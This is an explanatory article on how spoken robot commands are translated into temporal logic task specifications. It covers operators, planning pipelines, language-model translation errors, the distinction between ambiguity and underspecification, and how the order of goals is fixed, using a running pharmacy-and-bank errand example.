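# Handling ambiguous and underspecified commands when generating formal task specifications

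## How does a spoken command become a formal task specification?

A formal task specification defines, in a mathematical language, exactly which behaviours of a robot or software agent count as success. Temporal logic is a family of such languages. Its formulas specify what must eventually happen, what must never happen, and what must stay true until something else becomes true. Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 for checking computer programs, and roboticists have since adopted it to specify tasks.

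Quartey (2026) explains in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* why it is not enough to describe only the final state the robot should bring about, though that would be simpler. If the robot must reach the sofa while staying out of some region, a description of the final state captures the destination but not the region to avoid.

Writing temporal logic takes training that most people lack. They give commands in ordinary language, and a program, nowadays usually a large language model, translates the command into a formula. Ordinary language is looser than logic, however. One command may fit several formulas, or omit something that a formula has to state. Suppose someone tells a delivery robot:

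"Go to the pharmacy and the bank, and stop at the café if you can, while avoiding the park."

Most listeners would set off without a second thought. A translator has more to settle.

### Propositions, traces and operators

An atomic proposition is a basic statement about the current moment that is either true or false. The command needs four: p (the robot is at the pharmacy), b (it is at the bank), c (it is at the café) and k (it is in the park). A labelling function lists the propositions that are true in each state of the robot, so someone must first define which physical locations count as each place. The sequence of lists produced as the robot moves is called a trace. For example, a robot that leaves home, crosses the park, stops at the pharmacy and ends at the bank produces the trace { }, {k}, {p}, {b}.

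A formula accepts some traces and rejects all others. LTL takes "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→) from ordinary logic and adds operators for time, four of which matter here.

| Operator | Meaning | Example | Accepts | Rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | eventually: now or at some later moment | F p | { }, {b}, {p} | { }, {b}, {c} |
| G | always: now and at every later moment | G ¬k | { }, {p}, {b} | { }, {k}, {p} |
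| X | at the next moment | X p | { }, {p}, {b} | {p}, { }, {b} |
| U | until | ¬k U p | { }, {p}, {k} | { }, {k}, {p} |

The exact definition of "until" differs a little from everyday English. The formula φ U ψ holds at moment i if ψ holds at some moment j, with j ≥ i, and φ holds at every moment from i up to but not including j. Because ψ must eventually hold, a robot that keeps out of the park but never reaches the pharmacy violates ¬k U p. The formula imposes nothing after moment j, so the table's accepted trace can end in the park. The operators F and G are abbreviations built from U, where F φ means "true U φ" and G φ means ¬F ¬φ.

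Pnueli's logic describes infinite traces, which suit programs that never stop. Errands end, so many researchers use a version over finite traces for them. Bacchiani (2026) gives the rules for this version in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* and notes that the only visible change is that X φ is false at the last moment of every trace, because no next moment exists. The choice of trace also affects how long a prohibition lasts. G ¬k keeps the robot out of the park until the errand ends if the trace is finite, and permanently if it is infinite.

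Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces true-or-false propositions with numerical thresholds on continuous signals, such as a distance of at least five metres from the park. It also attaches time intervals to the operators, so F[0,600] p requires the robot to reach the pharmacy within 600 seconds. Each behaviour gets a robustness value, which is positive if the behaviour satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The size of the value shows by how much.

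### One formula for the errand

Here is a reasonable attempt at the command:

F p ∧ F b ∧ G ¬k

The formula requires being at the pharmacy and at the bank, each at some point, and never being in the park. It accepts both { }, {p}, {b} and { }, {b}, {p}, and it rejects any trace that contains k.

The formula also reflects several choices that the speaker never made. It permits either order, although the speaker may have wanted cash from the bank before paying at the pharmacy. The planner will therefore choose the order, normally the one that gives the shorter route. The formula omits the café, so a robot that passes its open door without stopping still satisfies it. Adding F c would make the whole errand impossible if the café were closed, so neither version captures "if you can". The formula applies the park ban to the entire trip, although "while avoiding the park" could also apply only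 to the café stop. It sets no deadline, so arriving after the pharmacy has shut counts as success. Touching the pharmacy's doorway for a moment and then leaving also counts.

A human messenger would fill most of these gaps using common sense or call to ask, but the software that receives the formula does neither.

### From formula to behaviour

*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes the standard procedure for planning with a formula. It starts by turning the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads a trace one moment at a time and tracks progress. For the errand formula on finite traces, five states are enough: nothing visited yet, pharmacy visited, bank visited, both visited, and park entered, which the automaton can never leave. A trace succeeds if the automaton ends in "both visited".

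The planner then combines the automaton with a map. Each node of the combined graph pairs a place with a progress state, so a map of 20 places yields 100 pairs, and an ordinary graph search looks for a path from "home, nothing visited" to any pair that contains "both visited". For infinite traces, the search looks for a path into a loop that passes through an accepting state. Every accepting path corresponds to a plan that satisfies the formula, and if such a plan exists on the map, the graph contains a path for it. The automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, though Tumova and colleagues note that in practice it is usually much smaller. With STL, whose signals are continuous, planners more often use numerical optimisation to search for the trajectory with the greatest robustness.

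The other use is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more reward. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for such learners, defines the best policy as the one that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. Standard learning methods assume that the current state contains everything relevant, but here the reward also depends on history. Arriving at the bank, for example, completes the errand only if the robot has already been to the pharmacy. *Do It for HER* (2026) describes the usual remedy of giving the learner the automaton's state along with the environment's state, so that the pair carries the necessary history. The rewards can be simple. One baseline in *RLAF* (2025) subtracts 0.1 for each step, gives 10 for reaching a state that satisfies the formula, and adds a bonus for each move that brings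 the automaton closer to acceptance.

In both uses, the original sentence is no longer consulted by the time the robot acts, so the later stages faithfully carry out any translation error. Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, found that language models sometimes write F where G belongs. In the errand example, that error gives F p ∧ F b ∧ F ¬k, whose last part requires only that the robot be outside the park at some moment. A robot that starts at home satisfies that part before moving, and may then drive through the park while the planner's guarantee still holds for the incorrect formula.

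Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, built and tested the whole chain from English sentence to controller for a two-wheeled vehicle moving among coloured regions. Claude Opus 4.7 translated 48.37% of the instructions into correct formulas. Their software computed a controller for 97.27% of the correct formulas it could handle, and every one of those controllers satisfied its formula. They did not run the wrong formulas, so the experiment does not measure the harm those would do. But the software computes the controller without using the instruction, so nothing in that step would flag a formula that the user did not mean.

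The robot's success is also weaker evidence of a correct translation than it looks. Bacchiani shows that a policy can satisfy a formula with certainty even when one of the formula's clauses has no effect. In his example, a rule requires a reset after a certain event. Two equally short paths reach the goal, one that triggers the event and then resets, and one that avoids the event. Both score the same on the usual success measures. The errand can hide a mistake in the same way. If the shortest route to both shops misses the park, the robot behaves identically whether the translator wrote G ¬k, F ¬k or nothing about the park. The error appears only when the route through the park becomes quicker, for example because of roadworks.

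### How a language model writes the formula

Early translators relied on hand-written grammars and accepted only restricted English. Later ones used neural networks trained on pairs of sentences and formulas, and most current systems use large language models. The simplest method is a prompt. Bayat and colleagues published one that lists the permitted operators, instructs the model to keep the proposition names and add no assumptions, gives six worked examples, and ends with the sentence to translate. Other systems have the model produce a structured intermediate form, which ordinary code then converts into a formula. Danso and colleagues had models build the formula as a tree of Python objects, with one constructor for each operator. This raised the share of correct formulas to just over 61% for the strongest models in their test, all from 2025 or earlier, compared with an average of 24.37%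 across all models and prompting styles.

A structured form can rule out malformed output entirely, but a well-formed formula can still misrepresent the command. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) replaces text generation with multiple choice. A model small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi picks answers to questions such as whether the command contains a place to avoid and which place that is, and a fixed program assembles the answers into a formula that is always valid LTL. A formula counted as correct if it accepted exactly the same traces as the reference formula for the command. The model was correct on 80.0% of 678 instructions for a robot that visits places and handles objects, 66.3% of 1,992 sentences whose formulas had structures absent from the training data, and 95.4% of 599 commands for a mine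 rover, where the designers had fixed in advance every pattern that a command could contain. Claude Opus 5.5, a far larger model running in a data centre, reached 91.0%, 74.0% and 97.2% on the same three sets. No grammar check can catch most of the remaining errors. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) gives typical examples from prompted models, which reversed an if-then condition and often dropped half of a rule about who may talk and who may only listen during a call.

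Such percentages need some care, because a benchmark normally stores one reference formula per sentence and marks everything else as wrong. Sometimes the error lies in the sentence rather than the translator. Bayat and colleagues had language models paraphrase their test sentences, then manually inspected the paraphrases that every translator had got wrong. They rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases, and average accuracy rose by about ten percentage points with no change to any translator.

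Showing the user the formula before the robot moves is not enough, because people read temporal logic badly and training helps less than one would hope. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) found that researchers in formal methods and robotics misunderstand LTL formulas in much the same ways as learners. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023) adds that experts overestimate how easily anyone can interpret such specifications.

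Most translators also output a single formula with no indication of uncertainty. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, observe that existing systems "invariably generate a specification for every input". The practical reason is that a planner executes one formula and cannot use a list. Developers also build this behaviour into their instructions. Bayat and colleagues prompt the model to output only the formula, so a model that detected two meanings in a sentence could not report them. Schön and colleagues specify in their problem statement that the translator must work without asking the user for clarification. When their system recognises nothing usable in a command, it returns the formula "true", which a robot could satisfy by doing anything, including standing still. They call this choice arbitrary, and none of their test commands calls for that formula.

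Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026) warn in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* that if a translator commits to one formula too early, the robot's behaviour can satisfy that formula and still differ from what the user meant. Their own translator returns several scored formulas when the grammar of a sentence supports more than one. For the errand, these could include one formula that bans the park throughout and another that bans it only on the way to the café.

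## What is the difference between an ambiguous command, an underspecified one and a mistranslated one?

A robot may carry out the wrong errand because the command was ambiguous (it had two meanings), underspecified (the user left something out) or mistranslated (the software translated a clear command badly). The user sees much the same result each time, but preventing a repeat requires knowing the cause. An ambiguous command requires choosing between meanings, an underspecified one requires supplying the missing information, and a mistranslated one requires repairing the translator.

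A reading is a meaning that a competent speaker could give to a command. Two readings count as one if their formulas are logically equivalent, which means that they accept exactly the same traces. The definitions are then short:

- A command is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct readings.
- A command is underspecified if it omits information that the formula needs, such as a time limit or an order.
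- A translation error is a candidate formula (one that a translator proposes) that matches no reading of the command.

Ambiguity and underspecification belong to the command, while a translation error belongs to a formula, so all three can occur together.

*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) contains a clear example of a translation error. The tool translated "whenever a holds, b holds as well" into G(a ∧ b), which requires both a and b at every moment. The sentence means G(a → b). The same mistake would turn "whenever you are in the park, keep your lights on" into an order to stay in the park forever with the lights on. Asking the user to choose between these formulas would be unnecessary, since nobody means the first.

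A better translator does little for an ambiguous command, because even a flawless one would have to guess which meaning was intended. The same test set included the sentence "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." Its author meant that b must hold now or at the next moment, G(a → (b ∨ X b)). The tool translated it as G(a → X X b), which means that b must hold exactly two moments later. Another reader might think b must hold at both of the next two moments. Cosler and colleagues accepted only the author's intended meaning.

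"Go to the pharmacy soon" is underspecified. Everyone would agree that the formula has the form F[0,T] p, but the words don't give a value for T. "Drive fast" likewise doesn't give a speed. Listing possible readings doesn't help here, because T could be any number. Someone has to supply a value, or the system needs a default.

Such an omission is easier to notice in some logics than in others. An STL translator that finds no time in the command has to stop or invent one. Fushimi and colleagues list commands without explicit times among the cases their STL translator does not yet handle in a principled way. LTL's operators take no deadline, so F p looks complete even when the command leaves out "by when".

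Missing constraints are especially easy to overlook. *AM-Bench* (2026) compares how language-model agents perform when a goal, a piece of context or a constraint is ambiguous or missing. When the goal was ambiguous or missing, the completion rate fell by an average of 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask. When a constraint was missing, the completion rate was 0.5 points higher than with full instructions, but every completed run failed the checks for that constraint. For example, if a user tells a robot to go home but forgets to add "while avoiding the park", the robot may go through the park and arrive sooner.

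### One sentence, two formulas

Fushimi and colleagues work through the command "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A." Every word in it is clear. The doubt is about grouping: "while avoiding A" can attach to "reach C" alone or to the whole choice. With A, B and C standing for "the robot is in that region", the two formulas are:

φ₁ = F[0,10] B ∨ (F[0,10] C ∧ G[0,10] ¬A)

φ₂ = F[0,10] (B ∨ C) ∧ G[0,10] ¬A

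Suppose the robot crosses A at second 3, enters B at second 7 and never visits C. φ₁ accepts this trajectory because its left half requires only that the robot reach B within ten seconds. φ₂ rejects it because the robot crosses A at second 3. A trajectory or trace that one candidate formula accepts and another rejects is called a distinguishing trace.

Every trajectory that satisfies φ₂ also satisfies φ₁, because it stays out of A and reaches B or C. The two mistakes therefore have different consequences. If the user meant φ₂ and the translator chose φ₁, the robot may drive through A. If the user meant φ₁ and the translator chose φ₂, the robot takes a needless detour or reports that it has no plan.

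Fushimi and colleagues identified the readings of twelve such sentences by hand, and their grammar-based parser recovered all of them. Seven sentences had one reading, and the other five had between two and five each, 14 in total. When they gave those five sentences to ChatGPT, it also returned 14 formulas, but only 11 matched a reading, so a translator that returns several formulas has not necessarily found several readings. For example, one command was to reach B and then C while avoiding A, but a formula ChatGPT returned for it banned the robot from A only once it arrived at C. The robot could cross A on the way to C and would then have to avoid A for fifteen seconds.

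The verdict "matches no reading" can be wrong if the list of readings is incomplete. Both φ₁ and φ₂ can keep the robot out of A until second 10 even if it arrives at second 4. A user who thinks the ban ends on arrival would want something closer to ¬A U[0,10] (B ∨ C), which is not on the list for this sentence.

A single word that refers back to something can also make a command ambiguous. In *NeuroSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) audited four data sets of English sentences paired with LTL formulas. One sentence, with place names substituted for its placeholders, tells the robot not to visit the bank before reaching the pharmacy, and after that to "enter and remain there". "There" could mean either place, but the stored formula ends with the robot staying at the bank.

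### How other fields draw the line

Requirements engineers, who write down what software has to do, have studied these problems the longest. In *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities*, Nair and Anish (2026) set out the usual four types of ambiguity, which they credit to Daniel Berry and colleagues. The errand can illustrate most of them.

| Type | Source of the doubt | Example |
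|---|---|---|
| Lexical | a word has several meanings | "bank" as a business or a riverside |
| Syntactic | the grammar allows several groupings | "while avoiding the park" |
| Semantic | the sentence fits several logical expressions | "every robot must visit a pharmacy": the same one, or one each? |
| Pragmatic | the meaning depends on context | "the pharmacy" in a town with three |

That scheme lists vagueness, where a word such as "fast" has borderline cases, alongside these types. Nair and Anish also describe a rival taxonomy, by Massey and colleagues, that counts vagueness and incompleteness as forms of ambiguity. Combining them is harmless when the aim is to find sentences that need rewriting. It is less useful for a translator, which can ask the user to choose between two ways of grouping the words in a command but can't list every possible deadline when a command omits one.

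*ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) separates ambiguity from missing information much as the definitions above do, but calls missing information "vagueness". Nair and Anish's main example is a demand for "real-time" analytics. A system administrator might expect an update every minute, an engineer might expect millisecond precision, and a manager might be content with an hour or a day. Nair and Anish class this as pragmatic ambiguity, but under Fang and colleagues' scheme it looks more like a missing time bound. Both classifications are partly right, since each person has a definite meaning in mind but a fourth could name yet another interval. A translator can offer the alternatives if someone can list them; otherwise it needs a number.

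*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) treats ambiguity as a property of language, and underspecification as a property of a request together with its context. "Go to the pharmacy" is underspecified in a town with three pharmacies, unless the customer has only ever used one of them. The word "bank" is ambiguous because it has two dictionary meanings, but "go to the bank" is fully specified for a robot whose map shows only one bank.

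*LHAW* (2026) defines "underspecification" more narrowly, as a request that cannot be completed without the missing information. It tests this by running agents, and calls an omission "outcome-critical" if they consistently fail. This is measurable, but the result depends on the agents, and one that guesses better could make the same omission look harmless. The definition also suits temporal logic poorly, since a planner can complete the errand without a stated order and still choose the wrong order.

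Protocol designers perhaps draw this distinction most exactly. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (Dang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studies the rules by which 5G network equipment exchanges messages. It models a device as a machine that receives a message m while in state s, and counts the next states that the specification allows. There should be exactly one. If there are none, the specification has a gap, and the remedy is to write the missing rule. If there are two or more, it has a fork, and the remedy is to narrow the text or have the devices agree on a choice.

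One gap arises when a command requires closing several data sessions and one of them is no longer active. One implementation skips the inactive session and closes the rest, while another disconnects the device. In the errand, finding the bank closed is a gap because the command has no rule for it, while the scope of "while avoiding the park" is a fork. Dang and colleagues call both forks and gaps underspecification. Of the 145 cases that both of their experts accepted, 105 were forks and 40 were gaps.

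Their study also shows that a search for omissions can easily report too many. They had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 search entire specifications without guidance. Of the 530 problems the models reported, 244 were genuine and 185 were choices that the standard left open on purpose. Speakers also leave choices open on purpose. If a speaker does not mind whether the robot visits the pharmacy or the bank first, the command omits nothing and F p ∧ F b is correct. But a speaker who does mind and forgot to say so would use the same words.

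### Up to eighteen specifications

A few small uncertainties in a command can produce many possible specifications. In "Go to the pharmacy and the bank, and stop at the café if you can, while avoiding the park", the robot might have to visit the pharmacy first, the bank first, or the two in either order. The café stop might be required whenever the café is open, preferred unless the detour is too long, or merely permitted. The park ban might cover the whole trip or only the café stop. These choices are independent, so the command has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible specifications.

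Eighteen is an upper limit. The wish and the permission both let the robot skip the café and differ only in which successful trip is preferable, so a program that compares accepted traces would find 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 distinct formulas. Listeners might also reject some combinations as far-fetched. But one more two-way doubt, such as whether the ban still applies on the way home, would double the total from 18 to 36.

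Only three questions, with three, three and two possible answers, are needed to pick out any one of the eighteen possibilities. A missing deadline cannot be counted this way because it has no finite list of answers.

### Cases that resist sorting

The definition of a reading relies on "a competent speaker", but competent speakers disagree. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) warned that customers and developers can interpret a requirement differently without being aware of it. *Requirements for Tools for Ambiguity Identification and Measurement* argues that a tool can show only potential ambiguities, and leaves the user to decide whether they are real.

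Saha and colleagues ran into a disagreement of this kind over the word "first". Suppose a robot is told to go first to the pharmacy, then to the bank, and stay there, and it passes through the bank on its way to the pharmacy. In the data sets, this consistently counts as obeying the command. Saha and colleagues count it as disobeying, because a speaker who bothers to say "first" presumably means something by it. They removed every pair for which the strict and loose interpretations gave different formulas, rather than relabeling the sentences.

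On SynthNL, a set of sentences built from eight patterns, this raised the accuracy of their own translator from 75.8% to 100% and that of ordinary prompting with a few examples from 76.5% to 97.4%. Nearly all the apparent translation errors on that set had been disagreements with the label about what an order word means, rather than faults in the translator.

Agreement between experts is weaker evidence than it may appear. Dang and colleagues report that two experts gave the same verdict on 147 of 157 proposed gaps and forks, or 93.6%. But each expert accepted about 95% of the proposals, and at that rate they would agree about 91% of the time by chance. The evidence is firmer in a study by She and colleagues, where two of the researchers separately labelled 188 agent runs for unjustified actions and differed on eight. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.85, where 1 is perfect.

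Other commands can be understood only by knowing the speaker's purpose. She et al. consider a user who tells an agent to "handle" a payment request. The agent could pay it, decline it, notify the user or ask what to do, and the meaning of "handle" doesn't determine which. They classify the command as underspecified and would block the agent from paying, because the context supports declining equally well. Such a rule needs a way to tell which differences matter, because a robot with two equally good routes to the pharmacy also has two supported actions but should not have to ask which to take.

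A command can seem complete but leave out its purpose. Everyone understands "go to the pharmacy" in the same way, and the formula F p captures the words, but a robot that only reaches the doorway fails a speaker who wanted it to collect a prescription. The command has only one reading and the translator made no error.

### How common is ambiguity in the test sets?

Several groups have counted ambiguous sentences, most of them relying on their own judgement. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) instead had a language model formalise each requirement for a dialysis machine five times and used a logic solver to check whether the results agreed.

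| Sentences | Ambiguous | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 36 hard examples for *nl2spec* | at least 9 (25%) | Cosler and colleagues judged their own set |
| 193 from ConfoNL and SynthNL | 60 (31%) | Saha and colleagues checked by hand for unclear order words |
| 84 left in ConfoNL after that check | 7 (8%) | Saha and colleagues checked by hand for words such as "there" |
| 64 dialysis requirements | 12 (19%) | *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* flagged disagreement among five formalisations |
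| 15 software requirements | at least 2 (13%) | *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* labelled them when grading difficulty |

The *nl2spec* figure is weak evidence about everyday commands, because Cosler and colleagues had asked five experts for sentences that would be hard to translate. It may also be slightly too high for choosing a formula. One of their two published examples, "a holds until b holds or always a holds", can be grouped as (a U b) ∨ G a or as a U (b ∨ G a). These are logically equivalent, because if a holds up to some moment and forever after it, then a holds throughout. The robot would therefore behave correctly under either grouping.

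The dialysis figure could be too high or too low. The five attempts may differ because the model made a mistake, or agree because it chose the same reading every time. Some requirements were also unclear only when read together. Two alarm thresholds covered flows of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" millilitres per minute, so it was unclear which applied at exactly 200.

Fang and colleagues found hundreds of vague or ambiguous requirements in two STL data sets, but they selected these for a test with human participants and did not estimate a rate. Their benchmark, AmbiEval, has 9,200 examples, which GPT-4o produced by making clear requirements vague or ambiguous, in proportions that the researchers chose.

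ConfoNL, a set of real-world task instructions, provides the closest thing to a rate of ambiguity in robot commands. Saha and colleagues' figures imply that they removed 14 of its 98 sentences for unclear order and rewrote another 7 for an unclear "there", or about one in five altogether. In SynthNL, 46 of 95 sentences had an unclear order, probably because an ambiguous word in a pattern is repeated in every sentence built from it. Neither count includes commands that left out a deadline or a safety condition.

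## In what order should several goals be done when the command does not say?

The errand mentions the pharmacy before the bank, which may be an instruction to go there first or just the order in which the two places came to mind. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos et al., 2019) begins with the same ambiguity in a simpler requirement, "the robot shall visit the kitchen and the office". This could mean visiting both rooms in any order, or the kitchen and then the office.

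Even a translator that knows the pharmacy comes first still has a choice of formulas, because a rule about order can be more or less strict. Here are four formulas for "go to the pharmacy and the bank", from weakest to strongest:

| Name | Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unordered | F p ∧ F b | the robot is at each place at some moment |
| Sequenced | F(p ∧ F b) | some bank moment comes at or after some pharmacy moment |
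| Ordered | (¬b U p) ∧ F b | no bank moment comes before the first pharmacy moment |
| Strictly later | ¬b U (p ∧ ¬b ∧ X F b) | some pharmacy moment comes before every bank moment |

The last three also require both visits, so each formula implies the one above it. If the robot is at the pharmacy at some moment before it is ever at the bank, then it cannot be at the bank before its first pharmacy visit, so the ordered formula holds. If the ordered formula holds, the robot reaches the bank at some moment and the pharmacy no later than that, so the sequenced formula holds too. The sequenced formula requires both visits, which is all the unordered formula requires.

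None of these implications runs the other way, as three distinguishing traces show:

| Trace | Unordered | Sequenced | Ordered | Strictly later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {b}, {p} | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| {b}, {p}, {b} | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| {p, b} | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |

All four formulas accept {p}, {b}, so you can't tell which one a robot was given if it goes straight from the pharmacy to the bank. The other traces do occur in practice. A robot produces {b}, {p}, {b} if the only road to the pharmacy runs through the bank's forecourt and the map counts the forecourt as part of the bank. It produces {p, b} if the bank has a counter inside the pharmacy. The disagreement over "first" that Saha and colleagues found in their data sets was between the sequenced formula and the ordered one.

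### The catalogue of robotic missions

Menghi and colleagues collected 245 mission requirements from robotics papers and distilled them into 22 patterns, each with a template formula. Four of the patterns concern a single round of visits to places l₁, l₂, …, lₙ in which order may matter:

| Pattern | Definition | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Visit | visit the places in an unspecified order | F l₁ ∧ … ∧ F lₙ |
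| Sequenced visit | visit them in sequence, one after the other | F(l₁ ∧ F(l₂ ∧ … F lₙ)) |
| Ordered visit | also never visit a place before its predecessor | the sequenced template, and (¬lᵢ₊₁) U lᵢ for each neighbouring pair |
| Strict ordered visit | also never repeat a place before its successor | the ordered template, and (¬lᵢ) U (lᵢ ∧ X(¬lᵢ U lᵢ₊₁)) for each neighbouring pair |

With two goals, the first three templates are equivalent to the unordered, sequenced and ordered formulas above. Neither the strict pattern nor the "strictly later" formula implies the other. The strict pattern accepts {p, b}, {b}, where the robot starts in a shared building and then moves to another part of the bank, while the "strictly later" formula rejects it. The "strictly later" formula accepts {p}, {p}, {b}, but the strict pattern rejects it because it treats two consecutive moments at the pharmacy as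 a repeat visit. Taken literally, the strict pattern therefore doesn't allow the robot to wait in a queue at the pharmacy. For patrols, where the robot repeats its rounds, the catalogue describes a variation that permits such waiting.

Experts also confuse the patterns. Menghi and colleagues warn that someone who wants the robot to visit the kitchen before the office might well write F(kitchen ∧ F office), which still lets the robot enter the office first. Adding the "until" clause from the ordered pattern fixes this.

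### When does "and" mean "and then"?

In logic, F p ∧ F b and F b ∧ F p are equivalent. English "and" often also suggests an order. "John took off his boots and went to bed" would be an odd description of a man who went to bed and then took off his boots. Blochowiak and Castelain, in *How logical is natural language conjunction?*, compare the main explanations. The philosopher Paul Grice held that "and" has only its logical meaning, and that hearers infer the order because they expect speakers to recount events as they happened. Stephen Levinson later treated "and then" as the default reading for two past events, which a speaker can cancel by adding "but not in that order".

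Robyn Carston argues that the order can belong to the statement itself. Someone can deny that a man went to a bank and stole some money, yet insist that he stole some money and went to the bank, which would be a contradiction if "and" had only its logical meaning. If she is right, a formula that leaves the goals unordered can omit part of what the speaker said. On Grice's account, the formula captures everything the speaker said, and any order is an inference that the translator may or may not add.

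Blochowiak and Castelain tested these ideas by timing 66 French speakers as they read pairs of clauses. Of these, 45 read clauses joined by "et" ("and"), and the other 21 read clauses joined by a comma. Blochowiak and Castelain measured the effect of "et" by subtracting the comma times from the "et" times. Some pairs described events with no sequence (one person played the guitar and another danced), some described events in sequence (the plane landed and the passengers got off), and in others the first event caused the second.

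On average, "et" shortened reading by 316 milliseconds for pairs with no sequence and by 215 for sequences, but lengthened it by 123 for causal pairs. Only the causal pairs differed significantly from the others. If "and then" were a default that readers had to cancel, readers should have been slow on the pairs with no sequence, and they were not. The experiment also does not show that inferring a sequence takes extra effort. Blochowiak and Castelain add that many of their supposedly timeless pairs described simultaneous events, so readers may have inferred a relation in time there too.

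They also describe an experiment by Noveck, Chevallier and colleagues, in *Children’s Enrichments of Conjunctive Sentences in Context*, that is closer to a robot's problem. Participants saw a cartoon of two events and answered a question that joined them with "and" in the reverse order. Children said yes more often than adults. So adults, who give most of the commands, are more inclined to treat the order as part of the question.

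Both experiments used descriptions of past events, though, and a command describes something that has not happened yet. "Go to the pharmacy and the bank" also joins two places under a single verb rather than joining two events, which probably makes the order less prominent than in "go to the pharmacy and go to the bank". World knowledge can still supply an order, as when someone told to put on their socks and shoes starts with the socks.

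Other words give clearer signals. "Then" normally means that the actions happen in the order mentioned. "Before" and "after" indicate the order even when a sentence mentions the later event first, as in "go to the bank after the pharmacy". *Time after time* (2025), a study of how children understand the two words, cites an experiment in which three- to seven-year-olds interpreted both correctly even for events with no natural order. But these words don't specify how strict the order is. "Go to the bank after the pharmacy" fits the sequenced, ordered and "strictly later" formulas, whereas "only after" rules out the sequenced one. A comma gives very little evidence of order, since the French control sentences used it for both sequences and simultaneous events.

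### How test sets fix the order

The designers of test sets settle the question by convention. In *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) built Lang2LTL, a translator whose formulas are based on 15 of the catalogue's patterns. An example in one of their prompts translates "go to h a and b" as F h ∧ F a ∧ F b, with no order. "Go to A, but only after visiting B" becomes the ordered formula, F A ∧ (¬A U B).

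Older datasets translate "and" differently when it joins actions. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) quotes a sentence from one of them, GLTL: "enter the blue or red room and proceed until the green room". The stored formula is F((red ∨ blue) ∧ F green), so the robot must reach the green room after one of the others but may pass through it beforehand. Leaving lists of places unordered and putting actions in sequence is a sensible convention that matches the linguistic evidence reasonably well, but it is the designers' choice rather than the speaker's.

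The commands that Liu and colleagues gave to a real robot often specify whether order matters. One lists five landmarks and adds "in any order", and another ends a list with "in that exact order". The phrase "in any order" would be unnecessary if a plain list were clear about order.

Templates can copy one doubtful decision about order into many entries, as in SynthNL. English and colleagues started from 43 sentence-formula pairs, 36 of them from *nl2spec*, and generated about 22,000 entries by filling in different actions and objects.

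Each of their entries also comes with one trace that satisfies the formula and one that violates it. These traces could expose a wrong order if they were chosen for that purpose. If the ordered formula is correct, accepting {p, b} rules out the "strictly later" formula, and rejecting {b}, {p}, {b} rules out the two weaker ones. All four formulas would pass an easier test, such as accepting {p}, {b} and rejecting a trace that never reaches the bank.

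*Learning a natural-language to LTL executable semantic parser for grounded robotics* (2020) collected descriptions from people who had not seen the formula. This method gives more natural sentences, but ambiguity about order remains, because someone who watches a robot make two stops cannot tell from one run whether the reverse order would also have been acceptable.

### How fast the choices grow

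A partial order says which goal comes first for some pairs of goals and leaves the other pairs open. Two goals have three partial orders: pharmacy first, bank first, or no order. Adding the café as a third goal gives 19:

- 1 with no order at all
- 6 that order a single pair
- 3 that put one goal before the other two
- 3 that put two goals before the third
- 6 complete sequences

If "before" has only one meaning, two goals have three possible orderings (one comes first, the other does, or the order is left open), and four goals have 219. If "before" can mean sequenced, ordered or strictly later, even two goals have seven possible formulas. A translator could show a user three options but hardly 219, so it needs a default for most pairs in a longer errand.

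### What each mistake costs

If the speaker doesn't mind the order but the translator writes the ordered formula, any plan that satisfies it still completes the errand, because the ordered formula implies the unordered one. However, requiring an order can make the trip longer or leave no plan that satisfies the formula.

If the bank is five minutes from home and the pharmacy is five minutes further along the same road, visiting the bank first takes ten minutes and visiting the pharmacy first takes fifteen. *MightyPPL* (2025), a paper on verifying real-time requirements, includes a version of the sequenced visit in which the robot must finish within m time units. With a limit of twelve minutes, an unwanted requirement to visit the pharmacy first makes the errand impossible. If the road runs through the bank's grounds, that requirement is impossible to meet with any limit, because the robot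 cannot reach the pharmacy without first being at the bank.

A required order can make a task impossible when combined with a prohibition. Liu and colleagues tested a command that told the robot to go to the kitchen counter and then the brown desk, and to avoid the doorway after visiting the counter. The planner found the task unsatisfiable and aborted, presumably because the doorway lay between the two. Without the word "then", the robot could have visited the desk first and finished at the counter.

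Now suppose the order matters and the translator leaves it out. The speaker wants the robot to collect a refund at the pharmacy and deposit it at the bank. Given F p ∧ F b, the planner chooses the shorter route, which visits the bank first, and the robot arrives with nothing to deposit. Because the trace satisfies the formula, this error goes unnoticed, whereas an unwanted ordering constraint shows up as a detour or a failure to find a plan.

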